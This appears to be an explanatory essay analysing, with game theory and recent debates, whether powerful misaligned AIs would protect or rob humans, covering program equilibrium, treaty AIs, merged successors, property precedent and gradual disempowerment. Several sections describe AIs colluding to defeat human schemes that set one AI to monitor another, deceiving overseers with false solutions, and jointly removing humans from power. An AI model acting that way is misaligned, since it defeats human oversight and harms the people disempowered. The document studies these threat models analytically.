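| **A and B rob C together** | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **A and B fight** | 1 | 1 | 0 | none |

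Robbing C together requires less patience than protecting her. Agents with a δ of 0.55 could sustain the robbery but not the protection. More patient agents could sustain either, but each would earn more from the robbery.

Protecting C is still an equilibrium, because an equilibrium requires only that no single agent would gain by departing alone. A and B would gain by departing together, and then nobody would be left to punish them. Protecting C therefore doesn't meet the stricter definitions of equilibrium that game theorists also study, which require that no group can gain by departing together.

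C could stop working after the first robbery, but A and B would still have gained half a unit each and would go back to earning 3. Her guaranteed minimum is 0, and the folk theorem doesn't guarantee her more than that, however patient the agents are. The agreement would protect her only if A and B had another reason not to rob her, such as each fearing that a partner who helped rob C would rob it next.

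### Programs that read each other

If A and B meet only once, neither can retaliate later. But suppose each acts through a computer program that can read the other's program before choosing. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed that both can then cooperate by submitting this rule:

*If the other program is identical to this one, keep the promise. Otherwise, break it.*

The two programs match, so both agents keep the promise and each gets 3. If A submits any other program, B's program detects the difference and breaks the promise, which leaves A with at most 1. The same holds for B, so neither agent gains by switching, even if it doesn't care about the future.

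The rule is too brittle for practical use because it compares the programs letter by letter. Two agents from different companies might have the same intentions and still fail to cooperate because one program contains an extra space.

Tennenholtz extends the idea to any game with any number of players. The players all submit the same program, which contains an agreed plan and a punishment for each player. If one player submits something else, the other programs hold that player to its guaranteed minimum. Any feasible outcome that gives every player at least its guaranteed minimum can then be an equilibrium, even if the players meet only once.

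C gains no more from this theorem than from the folk theorem. Suppose A, B and C all submit programs that protect C. If only A changes its program, B's program punishes A. If A and B both change their programs, only C's program is left to punish them, and C cannot hurt either of them.

### Programs that prove things about each other

In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) replaced the comparison of texts with a search for mathematical proofs. The programs they studied include a cautious one and a trusting one, each of which searches all possible proofs up to a fixed length.

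| | Rule | Two copies meet |
|---|---|---|
| **Cautious program** | Break the promise unless there is a proof that the other will keep it | Both keep it |
| **Trusting program** | Keep the promise unless there is a proof that the other will break it | Both break it |

Most people wrongly expect two cautious programs to get stuck, since each needs a proof about the other, which depends on what the other can prove about the first, and so on without end. When Critch and colleagues put a case of this kind to around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, about 95% guessed that the search for a proof would fail and the programs would not cooperate.

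Two cautious programs can prove that both will keep the promise, as long as they can search through long enough proofs, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Consider this sentence: "If the programs can verify this sentence, both will keep the promise." Suppose they can verify it. Then they can also verify that both will keep the promise, and cautious programs that verify this will keep it. So the sentence is true. This argument is itself a proof of the sentence, so the programs can verify it, and both keep the promise. The same reasoning leads two trusting programs to prove that both will break the promise, so both break it.

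Inspection can therefore destroy cooperation as well as create it. Two agents that cooperate because each gives the other the benefit of the doubt might start sabotaging each other once each can see how the other works. Critch and colleagues advise institutions to adopt the cautious rule before they become more transparent.

The cautious program cooperates only when it can prove that the other program will cooperate too, so no program can exploit it. It also cooperates with many programs that are not copies of itself. But it won't cooperate with a program whose code is too complex to analyse, even if that program would have cooperated.

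A landowner is in the same position as that program. Even if she is perfectly reliable, she has no source code to show, so an agent that follows the cautious rule would cheat her. She also cannot read the agent's code well enough to protect herself.

These results concern programs that decide by searching for proofs, which today's AI systems don't do. Critch and colleagues think the results might carry over to any reasoner that can derive beliefs from other beliefs and reason about how it did so. The programs don't need to be certain that the other will cooperate. In one version, each program looks for a proof that the other will keep the promise with at least 90% probability, and then keeps it with 90% probability itself. Two such programs both keep the promise at least 80% of the time. The 2022 paper left open whether two cautious programs could find the necessary proofs on an ordinary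 computer.

### Treaty AIs

Even if two AIs cannot read each other, *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that they could redesign themselves to be visibly trustworthy, or oversee the construction of a third AI that both trust. Guive Assadi uses the term *treaty bot* for an AI that the parties to an agreement design together to enforce it.

In the opening game, the treaty AI would need the power to take more than 2 from an agent that breaks the promise. For example, A and B could give it control over part of their power supply. Each agent would have to check that the treaty AI treats both sides the way they agreed, which might be easier than checking everything the other agent could be planning.

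C would benefit only if A and B wrote her protection into the treaty. They have no reason to do so in this example, since each of them gains an extra half unit by robbing her together.

### Merging goals

Agents could go further and replace themselves with a single successor that pursues a combination of their goals. A standard proposal is a weighted sum,

U = w·U(A) + (1 − w)·U(B),

where U(A) measures how well the world satisfies A's goal, U(B) does the same for B, and w is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects A's bargaining power. The successor has no reason to sabotage itself, so the prisoner's dilemma disappears.

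The weighted sum can leave one agent with nothing. Suppose A wants paperclips, B wants staples, and both value every additional item equally. If a tonne of steel makes slightly more staples than paperclips, a successor with equal weights makes only staples, so A would reject the deal. The weighted sum divides resources more sensibly if each agent values additional resources less as it gets more. For instance, if each agent's satisfaction grows with the logarithm of its share, the successor gives A a share of exactly w. Paperclip and staple maximizers would do better to write their shares of steel directly into the successor's goal.

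People get a share only if the formula includes a term for them. Adding that term would reduce each agent's share, so an agent would agree to it only if people had something to bargain with.

### The argument that AIs would ally against people

Some proposals for controlling powerful AIs rely on setting them against each other. If misaligned agents want different things, they have no loyalty to one another, so people could have one agent supervise another and reward it for reporting any plot. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, an online essay, argues that this would fail with AGIs (AIs with general abilities at least equal to a person's).

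The case rests partly on the tools described above. Highly capable AIs could learn to specify their own values precisely, even if those values are at first hidden in a neural network. They could then agree to remove humans from power and hand everything to a joint successor. The argument assumes that people have not learned how to specify human values or check whether an AI shares them, so they could not join the agreement. Any of the AIs might be able to teach them, but the AIs would then have to share the gains with people too. If people forced an AI to explain, it could give them a false solution and they would not be able to tell.

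If Anyone Builds It makes a similar point about treaty AIs. If an AI proposed that people help it design a third AI that both sides could trust, people could not design a trustworthy mind themselves or tell an honest proposal from an attempt to cheat them.

The essay also describes *acausal* coordination, or coordination without communication. It argues that as AIs become better reasoners, they reason more alike, so each can predict that the others will make the same decision it does, including a decision to conspire and share the gains fairly. Humans reason differently, so they are left out. Assuming that agents will reach the same decision is much stronger than assuming they can read code. Two agents might reason about physics in very similar ways and still make different decisions about whether to cheat, particularly if one is stronger.

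The essay's simpler argument, which doesn't depend on such exotic methods, is that the strong negotiate with one another more often, and with better understanding, than they do with the weak. In its example, two rival colonial powers arrive in a tribe's territory. A clever member of the tribe offers to help one power trap the other in return for protection. The powers hate each other more than they hate the tribe, but they meet constantly. Hints of the offer leak out during their other negotiations, the second power makes a better counter-offer, and the two divide the territory. Neither power acts out of loyalty to the other, and the tribe is absent when they change the terms.

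How well AIs can collude against people depends on how much they trust each other. Suppose people offer an agent a reward of 4 for reporting a plot. If both agents stay silent, the plot succeeds and each gets 10, but an agent that stays silent while the other reports gets 0. Staying silent is then the better choice only if the agent is at least 40% sure that the other will too. With a reward of 9, the agent has to be at least 90% sure. A large reward can therefore protect people while the agents distrust each other, provided the agents believe that people will pay it. Once the agents can verify that they both intend to stay silent, even a reward of 9 won't be enough, because each expects 10 from the plot.

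A reader commenting on the essay objects that AIs partly sharing human values would form a coalition around those values, forcing the fully misaligned ones to form their own. Like Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's argument for many AIs, this doesn't help if none of the powerful agents cares about people.

### Why the alliance might fail

Assadi thinks AIs will probably coordinate better than people do today, but doubts that they will act as a single agent. He argues that neural networks are opaque even to themselves and resemble brains more than formally verifiable software. An AI could give a rival its *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, without making its plans clear. He even questions whether sharing weights would give AIs an advantage over people, whose brains can also be scanned.

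Treaty AIs have a related weakness, because one party could hide a back door in the design during construction. Less sophisticated parties might be unable to find it, or to contribute to the design at all. That would exclude less capable AIs for much the same reason it excludes people.

Intelligence doesn't remove the two obstacles to bargaining that Fearon identified either. An agent might want to prove its strength to get a better deal, but showing a rival how its defences work could help the rival defeat them. Opening its code to prove its honesty makes this worse, because the code may also reveal its weak points and the worst terms it would accept. And if neither agent can bind its future self, a fair division lasts only until one becomes strong enough to take the rest.

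The *Common-Sense Case* acknowledges that an AI might try to sabotage the joint successor for its own benefit. It replies that humans sometimes agree on treaties, so superintelligent AIs surely could too, perhaps using cryptography. Superintelligent AIs might also rebuild themselves in a form others can read, which would answer Assadi's point about opacity. His objection is therefore strongest for AIs that resemble today's neural networks, and it could become much weaker later.

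Inspection also doesn't have to be perfect to help the strong. Suppose that B discovers a planned betrayal in advance with probability c, and breaks the promise too when it does. A then gets 1 instead of 5 in that round, or 5 − 4c on average, and the patience condition becomes

δ ≥ (2 − 4c)/(4 − 4c).

If inspection catches a quarter of planned betrayals, the required δ falls from 0.5 to 0.33. If it catches half, even an agent that cares nothing about the future keeps its promise. The calculation leaves out false alarms, which would cause needless fights, but it suggests that two strong agents could cooperate quite well without being able to read each other fully. It does not require them to spare C.

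Assadi's reply is therefore more convincing against perfect coordination than against an alliance that coordinates just well enough to rob people. It matters most if inspection remains so poor that the agents must judge each other mainly by past behaviour. In that case, he argues, the agents would have to consider what robbing people would lead their allies to expect of them.

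## Fear of being the next target

In most societies, some majority could rob a minority and get away with it. In his 1994 essay on software copies of human brains, Hanson imagined short people killing all the tall people one night. They might well succeed, but the next victims could be blond people, and no short person could be sure of escaping every later attack. Hanson thought such revolts are rare partly for this reason and partly because some of a short person's best friends are tall.

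In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* (2009), Hanson applied the argument to future robots. A society could seize everything its retirees own and stop supporting people who produce nothing, but he gave two reasons why societies don't. Organising the robbery takes resources, so the victims must own enough to make it worthwhile. The first robbery also makes the next one easier to organise, so everyone who joins has to fear being robbed in a later round. Hanson saw no more reason for robots to exterminate people than for people to exterminate everyone over 100, as long as the robots gained power gradually and kept to the same law throughout.

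If this is right, the fear of being the next target protects even a landowner who can't hurt anyone and has nothing to sell. Two strong agents that could either protect her or rob her together would have a reason to protect her, since each would worry that its partner might turn on it next.

### Law as a promise to side with the victim

Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants until a stronger one forms. The fighting harms everyone, and most agents can expect to be on the losing side at some point. A large group can end this if its members promise in advance to side with the victim of any robbery, whether or not they like the victim. A robber then faces the combined strength of everyone else, however weak the victim is.

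The promise to side with victims works as long as agents with more than half of the total power keep it. In this sense, a parliament that legalised robbing left-handed people would be breaking the law even if it followed every procedure, because the majority would have broken that promise.

To rob a minority safely, an agent has to persuade a majority to abandon the promise at the same time. Anyone it approaches can report it, and may face punishment for keeping quiet. If each agent independently has a 5% chance of reporting the plot, a plotter that needs one partner has a 95% chance of avoiding a report, while one that needs 50 has about an 8% chance (0.95⁵⁰). A law among a hundred agents of similar strength would therefore be much harder to overturn than a law among three. The number of powerless people living alongside them makes no difference, because the plotter doesn't need their help.

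Human societies are imperfect evidence for this theory, since people may leave retirees alone out of compassion, which misaligned agents lack. A better test is how societies treat people whom most others would happily see robbed, such as convicted criminals. Criminals are often treated badly, but those in prison usually keep any home they own. The law seems to give some protection even to people who get little sympathy, although hated minorities have often lost their property under a legal pretext.

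Guive Assadi argues that respect for property isn't an innate human value. Hunter-gatherers expect a successful hunter to share his kill, and have ridiculed, shunned and sometimes murdered hunters who refused. In his view, large societies protect property because doing so solves a coordination problem, so AIs without human instincts could protect it for the same reason. This makes it plausible that AIs would have property rights, but it is weaker evidence that they would extend those rights to owners with nothing to offer, because the human societies that do so can also rely on sympathy.

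### The price of a precedent

Assadi's main example is Alaska, whose non-federal property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of all their rights, and Alaska would lose the resulting war. Assadi accepts that other Americans care about Alaskans, but thinks the other states refrain mainly because total expropriation would destroy trust in property everywhere.

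Shared equally among some 340 million other Americans, the loot would come to about $3,000 each. Someone with a house and savings worth $300,000 would lose by the deal if it raised her chance of later losing everything by more than one percentage point. More generally, an agent gains from joining a robbery only if

g > p × V,

where g is its share of the loot, V is what it would lose as a later victim, and p is the amount by which the first robbery raises the probability of that loss. An agent that owns 1000 and expects to get 20 from robbing people should refuse if p is above 2%. If the agent becomes ten times as rich and the loot stays the same, it should refuse if p is above 0.2%. The argument therefore gets stronger as people's share of total wealth shrinks, provided that p doesn't shrink as well.

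A robbery can also harm an agent that is certain it will never be robbed itself. If others fear for their property, they work and invest less, which leaves less for the agent to buy. Assadi's evidence is War Communism, the policy under which the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and requisitioned crops between 1918 and 1921. On AXRP, he said industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40%, and the population of Moscow and what is now St Petersburg by almost 60%.

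The world war and the civil war contributed to that collapse. The Bolsheviks also robbed the people who grew the grain and ran the factories. In Assadi's scenario, by contrast, AIs do all the work and people live off rents and shares, so seizing the shares would reduce production only if the AIs took it as a warning about their own property. This loss, too, therefore depends on p.

### Why useful agents might worry

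Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, doubted that working AIs would take it as a warning. An Alaskan is in much the same position as any other American, but a person who produces nothing is in a very different position from an AI that does valuable work.

Filan and Assadi discussed an economy with people at the bottom and three grades of AI above them, each doing the work that suits it. Assadi expected the lowest grade of AI to see an attack on people and conclude that it would be next. Filan replied that the other AIs could choose whom to rob based on usefulness. The lowest grade still produces something, so they would have a reason to spare it and rob only people.

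Assadi answered that the lowest grade of AI won't stay useful. Once better AIs replace it, it will own whatever it has saved and produce nothing, which puts it in the same position as people. A rule that takes property from the useless would therefore be bad for these AIs and for anyone else who expects to become useless.

This resembles a pension system, in which workers support the old because they expect the next generation to support them. Suppose each generation of AIs can seize R from the obsolete generation before it, and will own V when it becomes obsolete itself. Each generation robs its predecessor only if that predecessor was a robber. An honest generation then spares its honest predecessor if

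δV ≥ R,

where δ is the discount factor over its working life. If each generation saves twice as much as the one before, V is 2R, so δ has to be at least 0.5. But there is another equilibrium, in which every generation robs the last because it expects the next to rob it anyway.

A known last generation would undo this arrangement, just as a known last round undoes the grim trigger, and the first AIs would then rob people. Filan suggested that progress might end with the most efficient AIs that physics allows. Assadi thought that even then tastes and ways of doing business would keep changing, so the best AI for making a fad product could lose its job when the fad passed. Such changes help as long as no generation can be sure that it is the last.

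An agent might also avoid becoming obsolete by spending its savings on upgrading itself or building a better successor with the same goal, so that its property always has a useful owner. A paperclip maximizer, for example, would have no reason to preserve its present software, because it cares only about paperclips.

Assadi asked why people couldn't be upgraded too. Filan expected that to be harder, because engineers can design an AI to be easy to upgrade, while the human brain did not evolve to be. If Filan is right, the AIs that can keep upgrading have little reason to expect that whatever happens to people will later happen to them. Older AIs that cost more to upgrade than to replace would still have reason to expect it, but they would be among the weaker agents.

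### Who survives a purge

Whether the strong should fear being next also depends on where the robberies would stop. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled this in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008) for regimes where no institution can hold the rulers to their promises. Each member of the regime has some amount of power, and in the version used here, any group with more than half of the total can eliminate the rest. The survivors then face the same choice again. Every member wants to survive, and prefers the other survivors to have as little power as possible, because its payoff is its share of the survivors' total power.

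The model turns on whether a group is a *self-enforcing coalition*. A group is self-enforcing if no smaller group within it both holds a majority of its power and is itself self-enforcing. The definition sounds circular, but it can be built up from the smallest groups:

- A single agent is always self-enforcing, because nobody is left to remove it.
- Two agents of unequal power never are, because the stronger can eliminate the weaker.
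- Three agents of unequal power are self-enforcing if the strongest has less power than the other two combined.

If the original group is self-enforcing, everyone survives. If it isn't, the survivors are the self-enforcing majority with the least combined power.

Suppose agent A has a power of 4, agent B has 4.5, and the landowners, acting together, have 1. The total is 9.5, so a majority needs more than 4.75.

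| Group that tries to take over | Power | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
| **B alone** | 4.5 | B is too weak to eliminate the others |
| **A and B** | 8.5 | They eliminate the landowners, then B eliminates A |
| **A and the landowners** | 5 | They eliminate B, then A eliminates the landowners |
| **B and the landowners** | 5.5 | They eliminate A, then B eliminates the landowners |

A refuses to help eliminate the landowners because it would be the next target. The landowners refuse to help eliminate either agent for the same reason. All three survive, even though the landowners would lose a one-on-one fight against either agent and neither agent cares about them.

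If the landowners' power drops to 0.3, the total falls to 8.8 and B's 4.5 is a majority by itself, so B eliminates everyone else. A would like to keep the landowners alive as a counterweight to B, but A and the landowners together have only 4.3. To survive in this example, the landowners need more than 0.5, the gap between A's power and B's.

Adding a third strong agent may not protect the landowners. Suppose three agents have powers of 3, 4 and 5, and the landowners have 0.5. The three agents are self-enforcing without the landowners, because 5 is less than 3 + 4, so they eliminate the landowners and stop there. None of them has to fear a chain of expulsions, because any two that turned on the third would then turn on each other.

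The result changes if the agents are more evenly matched. With powers of 4.8, 5 and 5.2, the two weaker agents would like to remove the strongest, but they couldn't trust each other afterwards. If they include the landowners, the group has 10.3 of the total 15.5, and no member has more than half of the group's power. The group then removes the strongest agent, and the landowners survive.

Adding two more agents, with powers of 4.9 and 5.1, puts the landowners in danger again. Two agents and the landowners no longer make a majority, but the three weakest agents do, with 14.7 of the total power of 25.5, so those three survive without the landowners. The weak are protected by a balance of power that would break without them, and adding strong agents doesn't reliably preserve that balance.

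A party with no power is never safe in this model. If the others are self-enforcing, they can remove it at no risk. If they aren't, some group among them is about to carry out a purge, and the powerless party can't help anyone stop it.

The model assumes that coordination takes no effort and that agents know each other's strength and intentions. Hanson argues that one robbery makes the next easier to organise, but a precedent can't have this effect in the model because organising a robbery already takes no effort. If agents were unsure of each other's strength and intentions, those with powers of 3, 4 and 5 might still hesitate to expel anyone.

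The other assumption, that B can't bind itself to spare A later, works in the landowners' favour. It is the only reason A protects them in the first example. If A and B could use mutual inspection to enforce a promise not to attack each other, A would no longer fear being next, and they would expel the landowners at once.

### The farmer and the eggs

The strong may also agree on a stopping point just because it is obvious. If Anyone Builds It points out that nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen in his barn concludes that he is a thief. His neighbours don't start locking their doors. In the same way, an AI could take people's property without other AIs concluding that it would take theirs, in which case p is close to zero.

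The line between people and AIs would serve as a *Schelling point*, an option that many agents settle on without discussing it because it stands out. If each agent expects the others to side with their own kind, the robbers don't have to recruit a majority in secret, so it no longer matters that a plot among 50 partners would probably leak. And if no equally clear line divides the AIs, the robbery looks like a special case, which could lower p. The agent that owns 1000 and stands to gain 20 would refuse if p were 5%, because its expected loss would be 50. If a sharp line reduced p to 1%, the expected loss would be 10 and it would join.

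The same page describes a city whose laws give most of the property, and all the big decisions, to mice. The mice vote by running over a board marked with options. We can safely predict that the human residents would take control, though not when or how, because a law that gives most of the wealth to those with the least power is unlikely to last.

That comparison fits a world where people still own nearly everything. Assadi expects AIs to own most property eventually even without a revolt, because they will earn more than people and invest their earnings. People would then be like mice that own one barn in the city, and the other residents would have much less to gain by taking the barn.

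Assadi also disputes the comparison with animals. He thinks people don't trade with ants because ants can't understand an offer. If they could, people might hire them to clean the insides of pipes. AIs and people can talk to each other, and large differences in skill don't prevent people from respecting each other's property. His example is that Amazon doesn't take the property of a man selling ice cream on the beach, though its contracts and software are far more sophisticated than anything he uses.

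Police, courts and voters support the ice cream seller. They are all human like him, and together they are much stronger than Amazon. His safety shows that law can protect an unsophisticated person when the powerful enforce it on his behalf. It doesn't show whether AIs would do that for people, which is what the example was supposed to establish.

On AXRP, Filan offered people's treatment of animals as a harder test. People who expect AIs to overtake them have a reason to set a good precedent by sparing weaker creatures, yet his impression was that most people who work on AI risk still eat meat. Assadi replied that most people have never considered the argument, while AIs will always know that better AIs are coming. He added that animals don't follow a rule against killing, so people have nothing to reciprocate. People may also doubt that future AIs will care how humans treated animals. Even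 so, the people most familiar with the argument seldom seem to act on it.

### How blurred the line could be

Assadi's main reply is that the line may not be sharp. He lists three replacements for today's property rights: rights for a single superintelligence, for agents with superhuman skill at coordination, or for AIs as such. A line based on skill is hard to use if AIs have many different levels of skill, because an agent near the middle can't tell which side it will be on. A line between AIs and people is harder to use if they work in the same organisations. Assadi also observes that most natural ways of dividing the world never lead to a war, and asks why the coalitions would be AIs against people instead of one mixed group against another.

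In mixed organisations, an AI loses something when others rob a person who is its supplier, customer or business partner. But this protects people only while the relationship is worth something. Assadi's scenario includes people who only collect dividends, and an agent can take their shares without disrupting the company.

Having many grades of AI also doesn't make humans hard to recognise. An AI can usually tell which of its colleagues are software, even in a mixed workplace. Uploaded brains and people with extensive machine implants would blur the distinction only if there were enough of them and the AIs that respected one another's property counted them as their own kind.

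### Strikes and copies

Assadi thinks weaker AIs could make robbing people too expensive for the strongest AIs, even if the strongest were certain that nobody would ever rob them. Filan worked through an example with him in which the strongest AIs make up 60% of the workforce, weaker AIs make up the other 40%, and people do no work. If the strongest robbed people, the weaker AIs might strike or demand higher wages to compensate for the danger.

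Suppose the strongest AIs would gain 3 units a year by robbing people of their property, and pay the weaker AIs 40 units a year in wages. If the weaker AIs demanded 10% more after the robbery, wages would rise by 4 units, so the robbery wouldn't be worth it. The weaker AIs wouldn't need to organise, since each would ask for more to cover its own risk. But each would do so only if it believed that robbing people made an attack on AIs more likely. A sharp line between people and AIs would also weaken their demands for higher wages.

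Filan pointed out that the strongest AIs could rob the weaker ones too and run copies of themselves on the captured hardware. Those copies could replace the reluctant workers whose hardware was taken, whereas Americans who seized Alaska couldn't fill it with copies of themselves.

The first of Assadi's two replies was that computers are easier to destroy than land. If weaker AIs knew an attack was coming, they could wreck the data centres they run on and leave nothing to steal. Filan thought that as computers became more valuable, their owners would protect them better. Both regarded this as an open question.

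Assadi's second reply was that some jobs may always suit small models, because using an enormous model for simple, repetitive work wastes computing power. If the strongest AIs destroyed the old small models, they would just have to build new ones. This gives them little reason to seize the hardware, but not much reason to respect the old models' savings. The replacements would start with no property, and their makers could design them not to want any. The strongest AIs would compare the cost of building them with the value of everything the old models owned. A strike is a serious threat only if the workers are expensive to replace, and this limits people's bargaining power too.

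A single reckless agent may also undermine the fear of setting a precedent. Filan suggested that each AI might have, say, a 0.5% chance of robbing people even if doing so wasn't rational. With 100 such AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one does is 39%. With 500, it is 92%. After the first theft, the others have less reason to hold back, because the precedent already exists. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, and thought that AIs might police one another to prevent it. A larger number of powerful agents therefore makes it harder to recruit a majority for a planned robbery, but makes an unplanned one more likely.

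### One law for everyone

People can influence how sharply groups are divided, even though they can't choose how many powerful agents there will be or how well those agents will trust each other. In 1994, Hanson recommended letting uploads live and work among ordinary people, and trade and lend through the same institutions. He advised against banishing them to space or the sea, taxing them especially heavily, or treating them as property. His reason was that violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations or segregated classes.

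In 2009, Hanson explained how integration protects a group. Its members hear early about a plan to attack them, so they can retaliate against whoever proposed it or suggest a different victim. The attack would also disrupt their dealings with everyone else. He wanted the same law to keep the peace among robots and between robots and people.

By this reasoning, giving AIs and people separate courts, property registers and legal codes would be a serious mistake, because every agent could then see where the law could stop applying. Having many kinds of AIs and human-machine combinations would make the boundary harder to find. Everyday trade and friendship across the boundary would make it harder to predict who would side with whom.

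Assadi would go further and let AIs own property, earn wages, refuse work and make contracts once they have goals that stay consistent across situations, which he thinks current models lack. An AI without rights has an obvious reason to side with other AIs against people, while one with savings would have something to lose in a revolt.

Filan asked why a company would pay to build an AI that keeps its own earnings. Assadi answered that the company could train the AI to hand them over willingly, or that the law could give the company a share. Filan objected that a company able to train an AI to do that could probably make it do whatever else the company wanted, so property rights would add little. Assadi agreed that this would be true if the company could keep that control forever. But he expects the values of later generations to drift, and wants a system of property in place before they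 do.

On AXRP, Assadi gave a personal estimate of 5 to 10% for the risk of an outcome such as human extinction or slavery if people followed his advice, and perhaps twice that if they didn't. He attributed much of the remaining risk to a single AI, or a well-coordinated society of AIs, that quickly outgrew the rest of the economy and no longer depended on it. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories.

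A law that treats everyone alike can still ruin the weak. Suppose the landowner's farm earns 3 a year on land that would earn 10 under solar panels, and the agents, who by now hold most of the votes, tax every such plot 9 a year. She can't pay the tax by farming, and even if she rents the land to an agent for the full 10, she keeps only 1. The agents pay the tax too, but they can spend the revenue on their own data centres. Because the tax applies to every owner, it gives the agents little reason to fear being the next target.

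## How competition penalises agents that protect others

People can lose their protections even if every agent that grants them keeps its word. An agent that stays off farmland has less room for solar panels than a rival that builds on it. It therefore earns less and has less to reinvest, so the gap between them widens every year. *Competitive erosion* is the loss of protections that occurs when agents that don't protect people outgrow or replace those that do, even if no agent sets out to harm the weak.

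### How a small cost adds up

Suppose two agents start with equal capital, which earns 20% a year. The rival reinvests all its gains, while the protector spends 5% of its own on keeping people safe. The rival then grows by 20% a year and the protector by 0.95 × 20% = 19%. After n years, the protector has (1.19/1.20)ⁿ times as much capital as the rival. Its share of the total falls from a half to a tenth when this ratio reaches 1/9, which takes

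n = ln 9 / ln(1.20/1.19) ≈ 263 years.

If capital earns 100% a year, the growth factors are 2 and 1.95, and the same fall takes about 87 years. Other costs give these times:

| Part of its gains the protector spends | Years at 20% growth | Years at 100% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,317 | 438 |
| 5% | 263 | 87 |
| 20% | 65 | 21 |
| 50% | 25 | 8 |

The protector never gets poorer. After growing 19% a year for 263 years, it has more than 10 billion billion times its starting capital. Its smaller share matters only where agents compete for something limited, such as land, votes or military advantage.

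But growth on that scale couldn't last, because the Sun puts out only about 20 trillion times as much energy as humanity uses today. If the two agents started at today's energy use and their use grew in proportion to their capital, they would need all of the Sun's output after about 170 years at 20% growth, or about 45 years at 100%. By then, a protector that had spent 5% of its gains on protection would still have between a fifth and a quarter of the total capital, while one that had spent half its gains for 170 years would have less than a millionth.

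### Fixed costs and delays

Some protections cost about the same every year, however large the economy becomes. Suppose each agent starts with 100 units of capital earning 20%, and the protector pays 1 unit a year. That is 5% of its gains in the first year, as before, but after n years it has

5 + 95 × 1.2ⁿ,

while the rival has 100 × 1.2ⁿ. The protector's share settles at 95/195, or 48.7%. Paying 1 unit a year forever costs it as much as giving up 5 units at the start. At 100% growth it costs only as much as giving up 1 unit, and the share settles at 49.7%. Faster growth therefore makes a fixed cost easier to bear, although it makes a proportional one more dangerous. A fixed cost is hardest on small agents. One with only 4 units of capital earns 0.8 a year at 20%, so it can't pay 1 unit for long.

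Feeding a population of stable size could take a fixed amount of resources. How much the agents lose by leaving people their land depends on what else they can use. If they are confined to Earth and have covered the rest of it with solar panels, leaving 5% of the land alone means giving up about 5% of their sunlight, whatever they invent. If they can build in space, Earth matters much less, because it receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. They would then give up very little by sparing it, though an indifferent agent would still need a reason to do so.

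Human oversight slows an agent's growth. Suppose a protector and a rival start with equal capital. The rival doubles its capital every 12 months, and the protector takes 13 because it waits a month for people to approve each round of investment. The protector's share of their combined capital falls to a tenth in about 41 years. If the rival can double in one month and the protector still waits a month for approval, this takes a little over six months. Competition would make it much harder for an agent to keep people in charge of its decisions than to keep them fed.

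### Selection among AIs

These examples assume that each agent sticks to its policy. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will also change which kinds of AI exist. He uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. None of these conditions requires genes. AIs would meet them if their goals varied, new versions built on old ones, and companies or other AIs copied the successful ones more often.

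Hendrycks imagines some companies telling their AIs never to break the law, while less responsible ones tell theirs not to get caught. An AI told not to get caught may obey the law almost all the time, but it can break it when doing so is profitable and safe. It will generally do better, so companies with less successful designs will copy it. Hendrycks calls such AIs selfish because of how they behave, whatever their intentions. Lions that kill a rival's cubs spread their genes without intending to, and an AI could likewise spread at people's expense without any ill will.

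Imitation can remove protections much faster than the table suggests, because an agent that sees a rival pulling ahead may drop its own protections long before its share falls to a tenth.

Hendrycks also expects AIs to evolve quickly, because many generations could pass in minutes. But the number of generations makes no difference if each copies the last one's goals exactly. A paperclip maximizer has good reason to build successors that also maximize paperclips, and they would probably treat people much as it did. Selection also requires differences between agents, so if 1,000 equal agents all pay the 5% cost, their shares never change. If one stops paying and no other agent stops too, it needs about 825 years to own half of everything at 20% annual growth, or 273 years at 100%.

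Selection can even favour protections. Suppose robbing people raises an agent's growth from 19% to 20% a year but carries a yearly risk of retaliation that would destroy it. If that risk is above 0.83%, robbers as a group grow more slowly than protectors, even though each surviving robber is richer than any protector. So agents with good reason to fear retaliation should not lose out in the long run by protecting people. The protections most at risk are those that mainly benefit other agents. If sparing people preserves everyone's trust in property, an agent that stops sparing them still benefits from the trust that the others maintain.

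Customers also influence which AIs spread. Hendrycks lists usefulness to the user among the traits that could help an AI spread, although an AI that only appears useful could spread too. As long as people do most of the buying, companies have some reason to build AIs that serve people. That reason weakens as people's share of spending falls.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this worry from individual AIs to whole institutions. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well today largely because they depend on people. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed around 60% for over a century. States need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which has given rulers a reason to fund schools and extend political rights. Even murderous regimes have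 needed people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs.

If machines replace people in all these roles, the dependence ends. A state that lives off taxes on AI profits has little incentive to listen to its citizens. A company that insists on strict human oversight falls behind one that lets its AIs decide. This can happen without any AI seizing power or conspiring with others. People might try to protect their jobs by law, but the companies that gain from replacing them can use their profits to influence the law and public opinion.

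Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may keep getting richer while their influence over the economy shrinks. In *absolute disempowerment*, the economy looks wealthy but people struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AIs outbid them for land and energy.

The first can lead to the second. Suppose a retired miner receives dividends of 10 a year and needs 2 for food. She spends part of her income, so her dividends grow by only 15% a year. The economy grows by 20% a year, and the price of food rises at the same rate because farms compete with data centres for land. After 38 years, she might have almost unlimited entertainment for next to nothing, but her dividends, though about 200 times as large, no longer cover her food.

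*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. An interruption would slow the erosion of the protector's share. At 2% growth, the 5% cost would take about 2,240 years to reduce that share to a tenth. But if machines had already replaced most workers and soldiers, slower growth wouldn't make states or companies depend on people again.

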